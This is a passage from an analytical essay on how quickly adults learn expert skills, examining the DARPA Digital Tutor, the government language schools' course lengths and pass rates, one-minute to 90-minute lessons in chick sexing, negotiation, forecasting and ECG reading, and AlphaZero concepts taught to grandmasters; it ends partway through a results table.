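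It is also uncertain how good these technicians were. Morrison and Fletcher described them in 2012 as representative of people with their experience, but in 2014 as the "go-to" technicians on their ships, whom their commands had picked out as especially capable. Beating the best people on each ship would be much more impressive than beating average ones.

The technicians' years at sea had given them little advantage on most of these tests. The classroom graduates had no experience, yet they did slightly better than the technicians on the written test and in the interviews, and somewhat worse at fixing faults. If nine years of work adds so little to what a test measures, beating people with nine years of experience on that test does not amount to nine years' worth of progress. Converting scores into years made sense for the SHERLOCK tests because experienced technicians did much better on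 them than newer ones.

Fletcher and Morrison acknowledge that the groups were small and that people may question the choice of groups. They reply that a training course should be judged by whether its graduates can do the job, and that if the test reflects the job, the designers may use any content and methods. This is a good answer for the Navy, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to know whether the Tutor's method was responsible for the results, because its graduates also covered the material in more depth than the classroom students did. Fletcher adds that the effects have survived considerable scrutiny, and he expects other tests to give different but still sizable results.

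### Security, where experience won

The ship technicians found and corrected far more of the security problems than either group of recruits. With four teams in each group, their lead over the Tutor graduates was not statistically significant, but technicians had also done better on security in 2009.

Fletcher and Morrison blame how the developers made this part of the course. The Navy recalled the main security tutor soon after the 2009 course began, and his last-minute replacements knew less and mostly lectured, so the developers had no good tutoring to copy. On this view, the result supports the developers' approach, because the Tutor's advantage disappeared in the one subject that lacked an expert tutor.

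That is plausible, but security may also depend more on experience. The classroom graduates and the technicians held the same Navy qualification, which requires a security certificate, yet the classroom graduates did no better than the Tutor graduates. People may learn to spot a weak password policy or an unauthorised program from years of looking after a real network. To find out, someone would have to add a properly tutored security section and repeat the test.

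The interviews are another reason not to call the graduates full experts. Three senior specialists questioned each person for 20 to 30 minutes and rated their knowledge of six topics, giving a 5 to anyone who knew as much as they did. The examiners could recognize the ship technicians by age and rank, but didn't know which course each recruit had taken. The Tutor graduates averaged 2.65, well above the others but only about halfway up the scale. The only 5s, three in all, went to one Tutor graduate with no previous experience in the field. After 16 weeks, most graduates knew more than the technicians who maintain ships' networks, but much less than the specialists those technicians turn to for help.

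### Did the software match the human tutors?

Recruits taught by human tutors in 2009 and those taught by the finished software in 2012 answered many of the same written questions. The human-tutored group averaged 144 points and the software group 158, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the software taught about as well as carefully chosen experts, that is a considerable achievement, because the Navy could reuse it without hiring 24 experts.

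The comparison is rough because the developers had three years to improve the lessons after the human-taught course. Fletcher and Morrison say that their results on fixing faults cannot be used to compare the two kinds of tutoring, but later claim a large advantage for the software. The first statement seems safer because the two groups were tested years apart.

Students taught by human tutors could also perform about as well as technicians with seven years' experience, so much of the benefit may have come from what the course taught. The developers had worked out which problems had taught experts the most, and the 16-week course consisted almost entirely of those problems.

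### Unemployed veterans and $73,000 salaries

Military veterans looking for civilian work were the next to use the Tutor, in an 18-week version of the course. Of 100 who started, 97 finished, and nobody dropped out for academic reasons. According to Fletcher and Morrison, all but one of those who looked for a job in the field had one within six months. Their median salary was $73,000, about what a network administrator with three to five years' experience earned. Fletcher instead reports that all 77 graduates who looked for work found it and that $73,000 was the average salary.

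This shows that the course could work outside the Navy, and almost no one gave up. But the study had no comparison group, and these veterans had good prospects to begin with. They averaged 87 on the armed forces' ability test, and 44 of the 101 accepted had a bachelor's degree. Although Fletcher describes most of them as unemployed, his table lists 56 with full-time or part-time jobs. Salary is also an indirect measure of skill, because it depends on where people live and the rest of their CVs.

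### Why few others have built one

When Morrison and Fletcher wrote their 2012 report, nobody had yet measured how well the graduates retained what they had learned. The practical exercises had taken place within about a month of the end of the course. Morrison and Fletcher recommended testing both sets of recruits again after 12 to 18 months, and examining later requests for help from ships to see whether the graduates had made a difference. Without such results, the Navy could not know whether the graduates' skills would last into their careers.

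The evidence that the Tutor saves money is also weak. Fletcher and Morrison cite a 2010 estimate that the classroom course costs about $180,000, or 62%, more per person than the Tutor. Most of the difference comes from adding seven years of on-the-job training to the classroom course, assuming its graduates need that long to catch up. But people do useful work during those years, and in 2012 the technicians with more than nine years of experience had still not caught up.

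Whoever funds such a tutor pays long before anyone benefits, and the savings often go to a different organisation. DARPA funded this one from a research budget, and the Navy's ships benefited. Teachers cannot easily build one themselves, because the software needs expert programmers as well as people who know the subject and how to tutor it.

The software designer Andy Matuschak has collected what is publicly known about the system, and complains in *DARPA Digital Tutor* that the published reports are too vague to build on. For example, they state that the software used a model of what each learner understood to choose the next task, but not how it made the choice. He concludes that the developer was probably Acuitus, a Californian company that went on to sell training to veterans. Its founder has received more than $50 million from US government agencies, though not all of it for this project.

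Some of the people involved have since moved into teaching children. A former Acuitus employee who says he was largely responsible for the Tutor has started a company that seems to focus on early mathematics. Synthesis says it worked with the original team on a tutor for children aged 7 to 10, but Matuschak sees little of the original design in it.

As late as 2018, Fletcher wrote that the best way to get the technology out of the laboratory was still undetermined. Training people in a new subject this way would require finding expert tutors and recording them teaching a full course before writing much of the software. Finding and recording the tutors was the expensive half of the project, and the security results suggest that skipping this step would be risky.

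## Government language schools: how long full-time adult learners need

The Digital Tutor's results are hard to interpret because it is uncertain how good the experienced technicians were. Language schools avoid this problem by testing students against a written standard. The US Foreign Service Institute (FSI) teaches diplomats, and the Defense Language Institute Foreign Language Center (DLIFLC) teaches military personnel, most of whom go on to intelligence work. Since the 1940s, both have paid adults to study a language full time.

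### What the working level demands

Both schools grade students on the Interagency Language Roundtable scale, which US government agencies share. It runs from 0 to 5, with a plus for people well past one level but short of the next. A person at level 2, "limited working proficiency", can handle routine social situations and some work, and can understand straightforward factual material. A person at level 3, "general professional proficiency", can discuss most practical, social and professional topics and read about unfamiliar subjects with almost complete understanding. For example, someone at level 2 might follow a news report about a strike, while someone at level 3 could also follow an editorial that implicitly criticises the strikers.

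FSI's usual goal is level 3 in speaking and reading. DLIFLC sets a lower standard for its basic course, level 2 in listening and reading and level 1+ in speaking (written 2/2/1+).

The standard is not fully independent, because DLIFLC produces the listening and reading test that its own students take. The tests also change, so scores from different decades are only roughly comparable. *Language Testing Reforms*, from the diplomats' professional association AFSA, describes new FSI scoring that gives more weight to listening and no longer separates levels 4 and 5.

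### Spanish in 600 hours, Arabic in 2,200

According to FSI, which draws on about 70 years of teaching, English speakers usually need 24 weeks, or 600 class hours, to reach level 3 in Spanish. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, report that FSI's training in Arabic and Japanese lasts 88 weeks. At 25 hours a week, the same rate as for Spanish, that is 2,200 hours.

DLIFLC's *Institutional Self-Evaluation Report* (2024) describes a heavier week, with six hours of class a day and two or three hours of homework each night. That is at least twice the four hours a day that Ericsson thought people could spend on deliberate practice, though not all class time is that demanding. DLIFLC's *Command History 2015-2018* (2024) lists the Spanish course at 36 weeks, and its *Language Schools* lists the Arabic course at 64.

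| School and language | Weeks | Class hours | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSI, Spanish | 24 | 600 | Level 3 in speaking and reading |
| FSI, Arabic | 88 | 2,200 | Level 3 in speaking and reading |
| DLIFLC, Spanish | 36 | 1,080 | 2/2/1+ |
| DLIFLC, Arabic | 64 | 1,920 | 2/2/1+ |

By FSI's figures, Arabic takes 3.7 times as long as Spanish. A diplomat who started Spanish in January and took no holidays could be working in the language by the end of June, while one who started Arabic at the same time would still be studying in August of the following year.

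The ratio at DLIFLC is only 1.8, but its fixed course lengths show how much time the Defense Department allows rather than how much a learner needs. The courses also cover more than the language itself. DLIFLC's *General Catalog 2021-2022* (2021) lists 12 of the basic course's 45 credits for job skills, military topics, culture and history, though students increasingly do this work in the foreign language.

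DLIFLC spends 1,080 hours on Spanish to reach a lower level than FSI reaches in 600. Differences between their students probably explain some of the gap. About two-thirds of DLIFLC's students are under 25 and only 17% have a college degree, while diplomats tend to be older and better educated. FSI's figure is also an average time to reach level 3, so it may leave out people who never got there, as the average for chess masters did.

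Both schools also try to avoid teaching people who are likely to fail. DLIFLC's students must score high enough on aptitude tests. In its staff manual, the State Department (2004) called anyone with a low aptitude score and no past success in languages "a doubtful prospect". FSI did not automatically exclude such people, but the offices that sent them were told to be ready to withdraw them early.

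### More than a quarter miss the pass mark

DLIFLC misses its targets even though its students are selected, its classes are small and nearly all its teachers are native speakers. The table combines results from its *ACCJC Annual Report 2024* (2024) and *2026 Annual Report Survey* (2026).

| Level reached in the basic course | Target | 2022–23 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/2/1+ (the pass mark) | 80% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
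| 2+/2+/1+ | 40% | 35% | 35.3% |
| 3/3/1+ | 10% | 8.5% | 8.4% |

Students who complete the course but fail the final tests may get extra teaching and another attempt, or the military may move them to a different job.

Pass rates are much higher when they exclude dropouts. DVIDS, a US military news service, reports that 91% of graduates met the 2/2/1+ standard in the first three quarters of fiscal year 2018. For fiscal 2019, DLIFLC gives a rate of 68.9%, apparently counting everyone who enrolled. Course planners need the lower figure to estimate how many people must start for a given number to finish.

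### The attempt to raise the standard

In 2002 the director of the National Security Agency decided that the military's cryptologic language analysts, who work with foreign communications, needed level 3. *Getting to 2+/2+/2* (Cutter, 2017) describes how DLIFLC responded with smaller classes, new technology, a better curriculum and more training for teachers. In May 2016 the Defense Department ordered DLIFLC to raise the basic course's standard to 2+ in listening and reading by September 2022.

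DLIFLC had lengthened its Spanish and French courses from 26 weeks to 36, but in April 2017 both were still having trouble reaching their targets for the year, and the school's historian noted that nobody quite knew why.

DLIFLC had planned to apply the higher standard to classes starting in fiscal 2023, but the Defense Department delayed it, and the school adopted the three targets in the table instead. Its leaders had wanted 75% of graduates to reach 2+ in listening and reading by 2022, but in 2024–25, 35% of students did. The difference between counting graduates and counting students is too small to explain that gap.

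Progress is difficult partly because each step up the scale takes longer than the one before. DLIFLC's intermediate courses aim to raise people who are already at level 2 in listening and reading by half a level, but only 76% passed in 2024–25. In the advanced courses, which aim for level 3 in both skills, 59% passed. Chess players' ratings similarly seem to rise less with each additional thousand hours of practice.

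### Courses have grown longer, not shorter

FSI's Arabic course lasted six months in the school's first year, 1947, when it was among the longest, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2017). It is now more than three times as long. The early course probably aimed lower, and the government had no common proficiency scale in 1947, so the longer course doesn't show that people now learn Arabic more slowly. But there is no sign that courses have become shorter. An official interviewed about FSI in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) said that newly hired officers were getting more weeks of training than before.

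DLIFLC's budget rose from $67 million in fiscal 2001 to $210 million in fiscal 2007. The school once averaged two teachers for every ten students, then moved to two for every eight in the easier languages and two for every six in the harder ones. By 2008 it had more than 1,700 teachers for about 3,000 students, according to Kruzel's *Language Institute Remains Responsive, Adaptable to Nation’s Needs*.

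Pass rates have probably risen, though it is hard to tell by how much. GAO's *DOD Training*, a 1994 report by Congress's auditors, found that a third of DLIFLC's students graduated below level 2, which implies that about two-thirds reached it. The improvement is large if that figure counts only graduates, since the comparable figure DVIDS reported for 2018 is 91%, but small if it includes dropouts, since the comparable figure today is 72%. GAO also found that many linguists' proficiency fell by up to 25% at the technical school they attended after the language course, so some may have started their first job below the standard they had passed.

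So the investment seems to have helped more people reach the standard, though no sooner. But a school that improves its teaching can either shorten the course or aim for higher scores, and DLIFLC chose higher scores. Its teachers may therefore have become more effective per hour even though its courses didn't get shorter.

It is also hard to tell which changes helped, because DLIFLC made many at once. Its plan for reaching 2+ combined immersion (a period using only the foreign language) with better teachers, recruits with higher aptitude and extra help for students who failed the test, so the overall pass rate can't show how much immersion added.

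In 2020 the pandemic forced all teaching online, which was the nearest thing to an experiment with technology. The pass rate fell from 70.3% in fiscal 2020 to 61.0% in 2021 and took two years to return to about 70%. The pandemic also disrupted students' lives in other ways, so online teaching may not be the only cause.

A chatbot could give each student far more speaking practice than a class of six or eight allows. But DLIFLC did not mention AI when its accreditor asked in the 2026 survey what lay behind any recent successes. It named data dashboards and its monitoring of entry requirements. A school could test whether such software saves time by giving it to a random half of a class and recording how many weeks each half needs to reach level 2.

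### Why Arabic takes so much longer than Spanish

FSI teaches both languages full time, to the same kind of student and to the same level, so most of the 1,600-hour difference probably comes from the languages themselves. If the State Department sends its best language learners to study Arabic, the difference would be even larger for equally able learners.

Arabic takes English speakers longer than Spanish mainly because they know so little of it when they begin. A beginner reading a Spanish newspaper already knows the alphabet, can guess words like *información* and *hospital*, and will find many sentences in a familiar order. In an Arabic newspaper, the same beginner can't read the script or guess that *ma'lumat* means "information". Everyday speech also differs from the written language, and for years DLIFLC students learned a spoken dialect alongside Modern Standard Arabic.

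A rough calculation shows how large the head start would have to be if learning time depended only on the amount of new material:

600 hours ÷ 2,200 hours = 0.27

What English speakers already know of Spanish probably helps them learn the rest faster, as well as leaving them less to learn. Otherwise, if Spanish and Arabic contain equal amounts to learn and an English speaker starts Arabic from nothing, the same person would have to know the equivalent of 73% of working Spanish before the first lesson, which is implausible. A person who recognises half the words in a Spanish article can guess some of the others, and so can learn from ordinary reading within weeks, while a beginner in Arabic has to wait much longer before ordinary articles are useful.

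FSI describes its quickest group of languages as "more similar to English", but it did not measure similarity directly. Its times come from how long students took. If FSI also used those times to group the languages, similarity is an explanation of the result rather than a separate measurement. Shared vocabulary is evidently only part of what makes a language quick to learn. English has taken thousands of words from French, yet FSI allows 30 weeks for French and 24 for Dutch, Danish and Romanian.

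### Are words different from concepts?

Learning a language may be very different from learning a concept. A language has thousands of arbitrary words, and nobody can work out from first principles that *kitab* is Arabic for "book", whereas the conservation of energy is a single idea with reasons behind it. A listener also has to recognise words at the speed of conversation, while a physicist can take ten minutes to decide whether the conservation of energy applies.

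The schools' totals are poor estimates of the time needed to learn one concept, because an English speaker who spends 2,200 hours on Arabic is learning a whole system and learning to use it quickly. DLIFLC's lower standard for speaking also suggests that fluency takes longer than understanding.

But a language also contains many concepts. Arabic forms most of its words by fitting patterns of vowels and extra letters around a root, usually of three consonants. The root k-t-b, which has to do with writing, gives *kitab* (book), *katib* (writer) and *maktab* (office). A learner who knows the root and the patterns can often guess a new word. A teacher can explain this system in five minutes, but the learner needs a lot of practice to use it while reading.

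The work also does not become easier once students know the common words. DLIFLC's intermediate Arabic course includes hypothetical statements, supported opinions and technical discussions in specialised fields, which require students to follow an argument as well as its vocabulary. Progress at this stage is slow, although this may be partly because students seldom meet the words they have left to learn.

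The effect of distance is therefore more likely to carry over to other subjects than the number of hours is. An accountant can probably learn a new tax rule in an hour, because it uses ideas she already has, but she would need years of mathematics before she could follow a proof in algebraic geometry. The factor of 3.7 is specific to two languages and one group of learners, and there is no reason to expect it elsewhere.

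## Short lessons that teach one expert concept: chick sexing, negotiation and forecasting

An adult who lacks only one concept may need far less time than a language student. In several experiments, people became noticeably better at a difficult judgement after a lesson of between one and 90 minutes. They learned to tell male chicks from female ones, read an electrocardiogram, spot an opportunity in a negotiation, or estimate the probability of political events.

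### Chick sexing in one minute

Egg producers want to remove male chicks soon after hatching, because males cost money to feed and never lay eggs. But easily visible differences such as the comb appear only about a month later. In the late 1920s, the Japanese discovered how to tell the sexes apart by a bump the size of a pinhead just inside the chick's rear opening. Professional sexers expose the bump with their fingers, look at it for about half a second, and classify about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy.

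Irving Biederman, a vision psychologist, had tried on and off for almost two decades to work out the difference between male and female chicks from published photographs. He and Shiffrar finally asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the part of each photograph that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bump was rounded in males and flat or pointed in females (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987, *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*).

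They put this rule on a single sheet, with two sketches of each sex and directions for finding the bump. Then they asked 36 students and university staff who had no experience with chicks to sort 18 photographs, half of which showed males. Half of the group then read the sheet, which took about a minute, and everyone sorted the photographs again in a new order. Five professionals, who had worked full time for an average of 24 years, sorted the same photographs once.

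| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Beginners who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | |

The beginners who read the sheet beat the professionals by about two photographs out of 18. They also began to find the same photographs difficult as the professionals did. The correlation between the two groups' scores on each photograph rose from 0.21 before the lesson to 0.82 after it, which suggests that the beginners were now using much the same cue.

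But the test made the professionals look much worse than they were. The photographs came from articles about rare and difficult types of chick, and none of the professionals had seen pictures like them before. With a live chick, a sexer can squeeze a little harder or softer to see the bump's shape change. The camera angle in one photograph made a female's bump look rounded, and all five professionals got that chick wrong.

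The study also had weaknesses as a test of the lesson. The beginners who read the sheet and those who didn't came from different universities, so assignment was not random. More importantly, Biederman and Shiffrar worked out the rule from the same 18 photographs they used in the test. Carlson agreed that the rule was sound, but the researchers did not test how well beginners could apply it to new chicks or whether they still remembered it a week later.

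### From 84% to a job in a hatchery

The professionals estimated that they had needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy with live birds. They took about three years, sexing roughly a million chicks a year, to reach their best performance, which averaged 99.4%.

The last few percentage points matter a great deal in this job. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid sexers one cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. For every 100 chicks, a sexer's earnings would have been:

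At 95% accuracy: 95 × 1 cent − 5 × 35 cents = a loss of 80 cents

At 99% accuracy: 99 × 1 cent − 1 × 35 cents = a gain of 64 cents

A sexer had to be right about 97% of the time to break even, so one as accurate as the beginners, at 84%, would have lost money quickly. Beginners would also have had to learn to handle the chicks, which takes skill and a sensitive touch.

Professional chick sexers said that after the first few months, they spent much of their time learning rare types, in which the usual difference in shape is hard to see. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of these types, with similar ones side by side, could teach them much faster, but they did not test this. Hoffman and colleagues' libraries of hard cases are based on the same idea.

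The early months of training could probably have been shorter too. None of the professionals remembered being shown a simple diagram; they had practised on live birds while experts checked their answers. Horsey writes in *The art of chicken sexing* (2002) that expert sexers often claim to have no idea how they decide. Yet some of the sexers in Biederman and Shiffrar's study described males as "round" and females as "pointy", which is most of the rule. Experts may therefore be able to explain more than their trainers ask them to.

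### Comparing two cases of the same contract

A principle of negotiation is harder to point out than a bump on a chick, because situations that share the principle can look completely different. One such principle is the contingent contract, an agreement whose terms depend on a future event.

Suppose a farmer is selling a field and thinks there is a 70% chance that the council will allow houses on it. The buyer thinks the chance is 20%. They could split the difference on price, or the buyer could pay less now and promise another £100,000 if the council says yes. The farmer values that promise at £70,000, while the buyer expects it to cost £20,000, so both would prefer it to a fixed extra payment of £45,000.

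People can understand such an example and still fail to think of it when they need it. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) explain in *Reviving inert knowledge* that people mostly recall past situations that are superficially similar to the current one, for example in their characters or setting. A manager who learned about contingent contracts from the example of the farmer's field may not remember them while negotiating a software licence, much as the physics undergraduates grouped problems by inclined planes instead of by the law that solved them.

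Leigh Thompson, Dedre Gentner and Jeffrey Loewenstein had participants read two short cases that used the same negotiation strategy in different settings. Half wrote down what the cases had in common, and the others wrote down what was important about each case separately. All of them then negotiated face to face in a third setting, with a partner who had done the same exercise.

Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (1999), in *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation*, found that business school students who compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy as those who studied the same cases separately. This implies that well under half of the students who studied them separately used it. Across the team's studies, comparison made students two to three times as likely to use the strategy.

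Comparison probably works because it helps learners look past the details of each example. A learner who looks for what a deal over a field and a film deal have in common can ignore the crops and the actors and see that, in both, two people disagree about the future and make the payment depend on what happens. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson found in *Learning and transfer* that novices used this strategy more often when they were given more help with the comparison.

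These are good tests of transfer because the negotiation differed from both cases. But the strategy always suited the negotiation that followed, so the results don't show whether participants would know when to avoid it. In the example above, the farmer should worry that the buyer might never ask the council for permission. Participants also read the cases to prepare for the negotiation, so remembering the strategy was easier than it would be months later. And because both partners had done the same exercise, only one of them had to think of the strategy. If each partner independently had a 40% chance of thinking of it, at least one would do so in 64% of pairs.

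### An hour of training for forecasters

The Good Judgment Project tested short training on a much larger scale. It was one of five university teams in a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Each year from 2011 to 2015, volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a Russian missile test before a given date. The project randomly assigned some of them to training designed to take no more than an hour, and *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports the results.

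The training covered common errors of judgement and several principles of probability. One principle was to start with a comparison class, a group of similar past events. For example, a forecaster judging whether a ceasefire will last six months could first find out how often similar ceasefires did. If 10 out of 40 lasted, 25% is a sensible starting estimate, which the forecaster can then adjust for the details of the current ceasefire.

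The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for each possible outcome. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the score is:

(1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08

If it does not happen, the score is 1.28. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The last column of the table shows the difference between the groups, adjusted for question difficulty, divided by the spread of scores in the untrained group.

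| Tournament | Untrained | Trained | Improvement | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% | 0.4–0.5 |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% | 0.6 |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% | 0.3 |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% | 0.3 |

This is a useful gain from an hour of training, though nobody became an expert. Trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each tournament, about nine months after it began. The project revised the training every year and returning forecasters stayed in the same group, so the results don't show that one lesson works for four years.

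A year of previous experience, by contrast, did not significantly improve people's scores. Forecasters may learn slowly from experience because they often wait months to find out whether they were right, and even then a single outcome is weak evidence about whether 70% was a better estimate than 60%.

The evidence is weaker for newcomers. In the last three tournaments, training improved their scores by 10%, 3% and 7%, but none of these gains was statistically significant on its own. Returning forecasters gained 13% and 9% in the second and third tournaments. The training may work better with practice, or people who found it useful may have been more likely to come back. The analysis also left out anyone who answered 30 or fewer questions in a year, so the results apply to keen volunteers, about two-thirds of whom had done some graduate study.

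It is unclear which part of the training helped. In the final year, trained forecasters who said they had used a comparison class were more accurate than those who cited no principle, while the section on political knowledge showed no benefit. But forecasters chose when to use each principle, and questions with an obvious comparison class may be easier.

Mellers et al. found that in the first two tournaments, training improved both calibration (events given a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time) and the ability to separate events that would happen from those that would not. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that divides accuracy into bias, the use of information, and noise, which is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. In an early account of the results, quoted by the blog Commoncog, Satopää said that the project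 had intended the training to reduce bias, but that it seemed to have reduced only noise. If so, the lesson made forecasters more consistent without helping them notice anything new about the world, which is useful but a smaller achievement than learning an expert's concept.

In a later trial, 153 business school students forecast American college football games, and less than half an hour of training also improved accuracy, though only modestly.

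### Reading heart tracings in an hour and a half

Some concepts are hard to teach with a rule because their cases vary so much. Doctors who read electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity, have to recognise the same disorder in patients whose tracings look different. They usually learn this over years, from whichever patients happen to come in.

The psychologist Philip Kellman and his colleagues have tried to teach expert concepts faster with perceptual learning modules, which give learners many short classification problems with immediate feedback. Kellman (2013) describes how the software chooses problems based on the accuracy and speed of each learner's answers.

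*Mastering Electrocardiogram Interpretation Skills Through a Perceptual and Adaptive Learning Module* (Krasne, Stevens and colleagues) tested an ECG module on more than 300 medical students and emergency medicine residents. For each tracing, learners had 30 seconds to choose one of 15 diagnoses. The software then showed the correct answer with a short explanation and arrows pointing to the relevant features. Learners saw a diagnosis again sooner if they had got it wrong or answered slowly, and stopped seeing it after three correct answers in a row, each within 15 seconds. The module contained 415 tracings, so they rarely saw the same one twice.

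Third-year medical students took an average of 88 minutes to finish, and the most senior residents took 46. In one group of 25 students, accuracy on tracings they had not seen before rose from 45% to 80%. The share they identified correctly within 15 seconds rose from 26% to 63%.

The residents improved most in speed. Before the module, the senior residents could usually recognise one dangerous kind of heart attack, but they did so within 15 seconds only 64% of the time. Afterwards, they did so within 15 seconds about 90% of the time. They remained slow or inaccurate on some other diagnoses, such as an enlarged left ventricle, for which their rate rose only from 36% to 46%.

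Krasne and colleagues also retested 110 of the students an average of 343 days later. Accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points a year. At that rate, the 35-point gain in the group of 25 would disappear in a little under three years, although forgetting usually slows over time. Students who had taken the module the year before still did better than others at the same stage of training.

Romito, Krasne and colleagues (2016) tested a similar module on ultrasound images of the heart. First-year anaesthesia residents finished the module and a test within 30 minutes, and six months later they were still much better than before the module. According to the *Research Summary* from Kellman's company, Insight Learning Technology, the residents' scores were by then similar to those of faculty physicians who specialise in anaesthesia for heart patients. But this pilot study may have been too small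 to detect a difference between residents and specialists.

Kellman co-wrote both studies and holds patents on the method. The ECG study had no group that spent the same time on another kind of practice, so an hour with a good atlas of tracings might have helped too. The test used mostly clear examples of a single disorder and left out irregular heart rhythms, which are an important part of reading ECGs. The students had already learned how the heart works, and Krasne and colleagues recommend the module as a supplement to that teaching.

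### Somebody already knew what to look for

These lessons were short partly because other people had already done the slow work. Farmers had kept chickens for centuries before anyone found a way to sex day-old chicks by sight, and Biederman could not find the difference in the photographs until Carlson circled it. His beginners spent a minute on the sheet learning what others had discovered. Similarly, Thompson and her colleagues already knew which strategy their cases had in common, and two specialists had confirmed the diagnosis for every ECG.

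Forecasting fits this pattern less well, which may be why the gains were smaller. A teacher can tell forecasters to use a comparison class, but not which one to use for a new question. One person might compare a new ceasefire with every ceasefire since 1945, and another only with those in the same region, and their estimates could be very different.

A short rule can also stop working without the learner noticing. Biederman and Shiffrar give an example from the Cold War, when NATO soldiers had to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. In a set of seven tanks shown in profile, all the Warsaw Pact tanks and none of the NATO tanks had turrets with a completely rounded rear. A reader can learn this in one sentence and classify all seven correctly, but would misjudge a new NATO tank with a rounded turret. To teach people when to distrust the rule, an instructor would have to explain the exceptions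 and the reasons for them, which takes longer than a minute.

A concept that no human expert has yet put into words is even harder to teach. A teacher may have to rely on well-chosen examples, as researchers did when they taught chess grandmasters with positions selected by AlphaZero.

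## Chess grandmasters taught by AlphaZero

DeepMind trained the program AlphaZero to play chess by having it play against itself, without showing it any human games. It became far stronger than any person, and it seems to have rediscovered much of what people know about the game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts are detectable in the activity of its neural network.

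In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people do not. They tried to teach some of these to four of the world's best grandmasters, who afterwards found more of AlphaZero's moves than before. Nobody could show the players what to look for, as Carlson did by circling the part of each chick that mattered, because no person knew what the concepts were. The results are encouraging but slight, since there was no comparison group and one of the four grandmasters improved by only one puzzle.

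### Finding a concept in a neural network

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that looks ahead along possible sequences of moves. When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, 16,384 of them in one of the layers the researchers studied. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of the study, represent a concept as a vector, which here means a list of weights, one for each number. The weights give a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position:

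Concept score = (weight 1 × number 1) + (weight 2 × number 2) + …

To find the weights, the researchers compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero chose with inferior sequences that its search had rejected. They looked for weights that gave the chosen sequence the higher score at every step. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, which were 2, 5 and 1 after the first move of the chosen sequence and 4, 3 and 1 after the first move of a rejected one. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 would give the chosen sequence a score of 5 and the rejected one a score of 3, so they would work at this step. If the point of a plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the chosen sequence should have the lower score instead.

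Many sets of weights can satisfy these conditions. The method picks the one whose weights are smallest in total, which leaves most of them at zero and keeps the concept simple.

To choose starting positions, the researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, on positions from AlphaZero's games and kept those where the two disagreed about the best move. The stronger version would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker one, so these positions probably depend on ideas that AlphaZero learned late in its training.

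### Which concepts were worth teaching

Most of the vectors were no use for teaching because they either represented ideas that people already have or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers first tried teaching each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They collected positions in which the same weights favoured AlphaZero's plan, and chose an earlier version that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of them. They trained this version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained the same version on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

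In the published examples, student networks trained on positions that illustrated a concept improved much more than those trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the networks taught the concept played such positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This resembles the compression of experience that Hoffman and colleagues proposed for people. The test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

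The second filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activity on positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games, and identified the basic patterns in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept from each set of patterns separately, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 would pass both.

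A concept therefore counts as "novel" if positions from AlphaZero's games describe it better than positions from human games do, even if a human has already had the idea. The grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching, so they could already find at least some of these plans on their own.

The first filter is also weak evidence of whether people can learn a concept, because the student was an earlier version of the teacher, with the same kind of network. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) cites a finding that sequences that look meaningless to people can transmit concepts between language models of the same family. A person may therefore be unable to see what one network learns from another, even when looking at the same examples.

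### An hour of AlphaZero's solutions

The four grandmasters were in the top 0.004% of rated players, and all had held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts and attempted four puzzles per concept in each phase. In a puzzle, the player sees a position and has to find the best continuation.

One published example shows why the puzzles were hard. White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls the queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This slow plan gives Black time to respond, but in AlphaZero's evaluation it is the only way to keep White's advantage.

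In the first phase, the grandmasters tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the moves AlphaZero chose. In the third, they tried to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. According to the preprint, the phases lasted two hours, one hour and two hours, and the players worked through them at home. The teaching in the second phase therefore took 15 to 20 minutes per concept.

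| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
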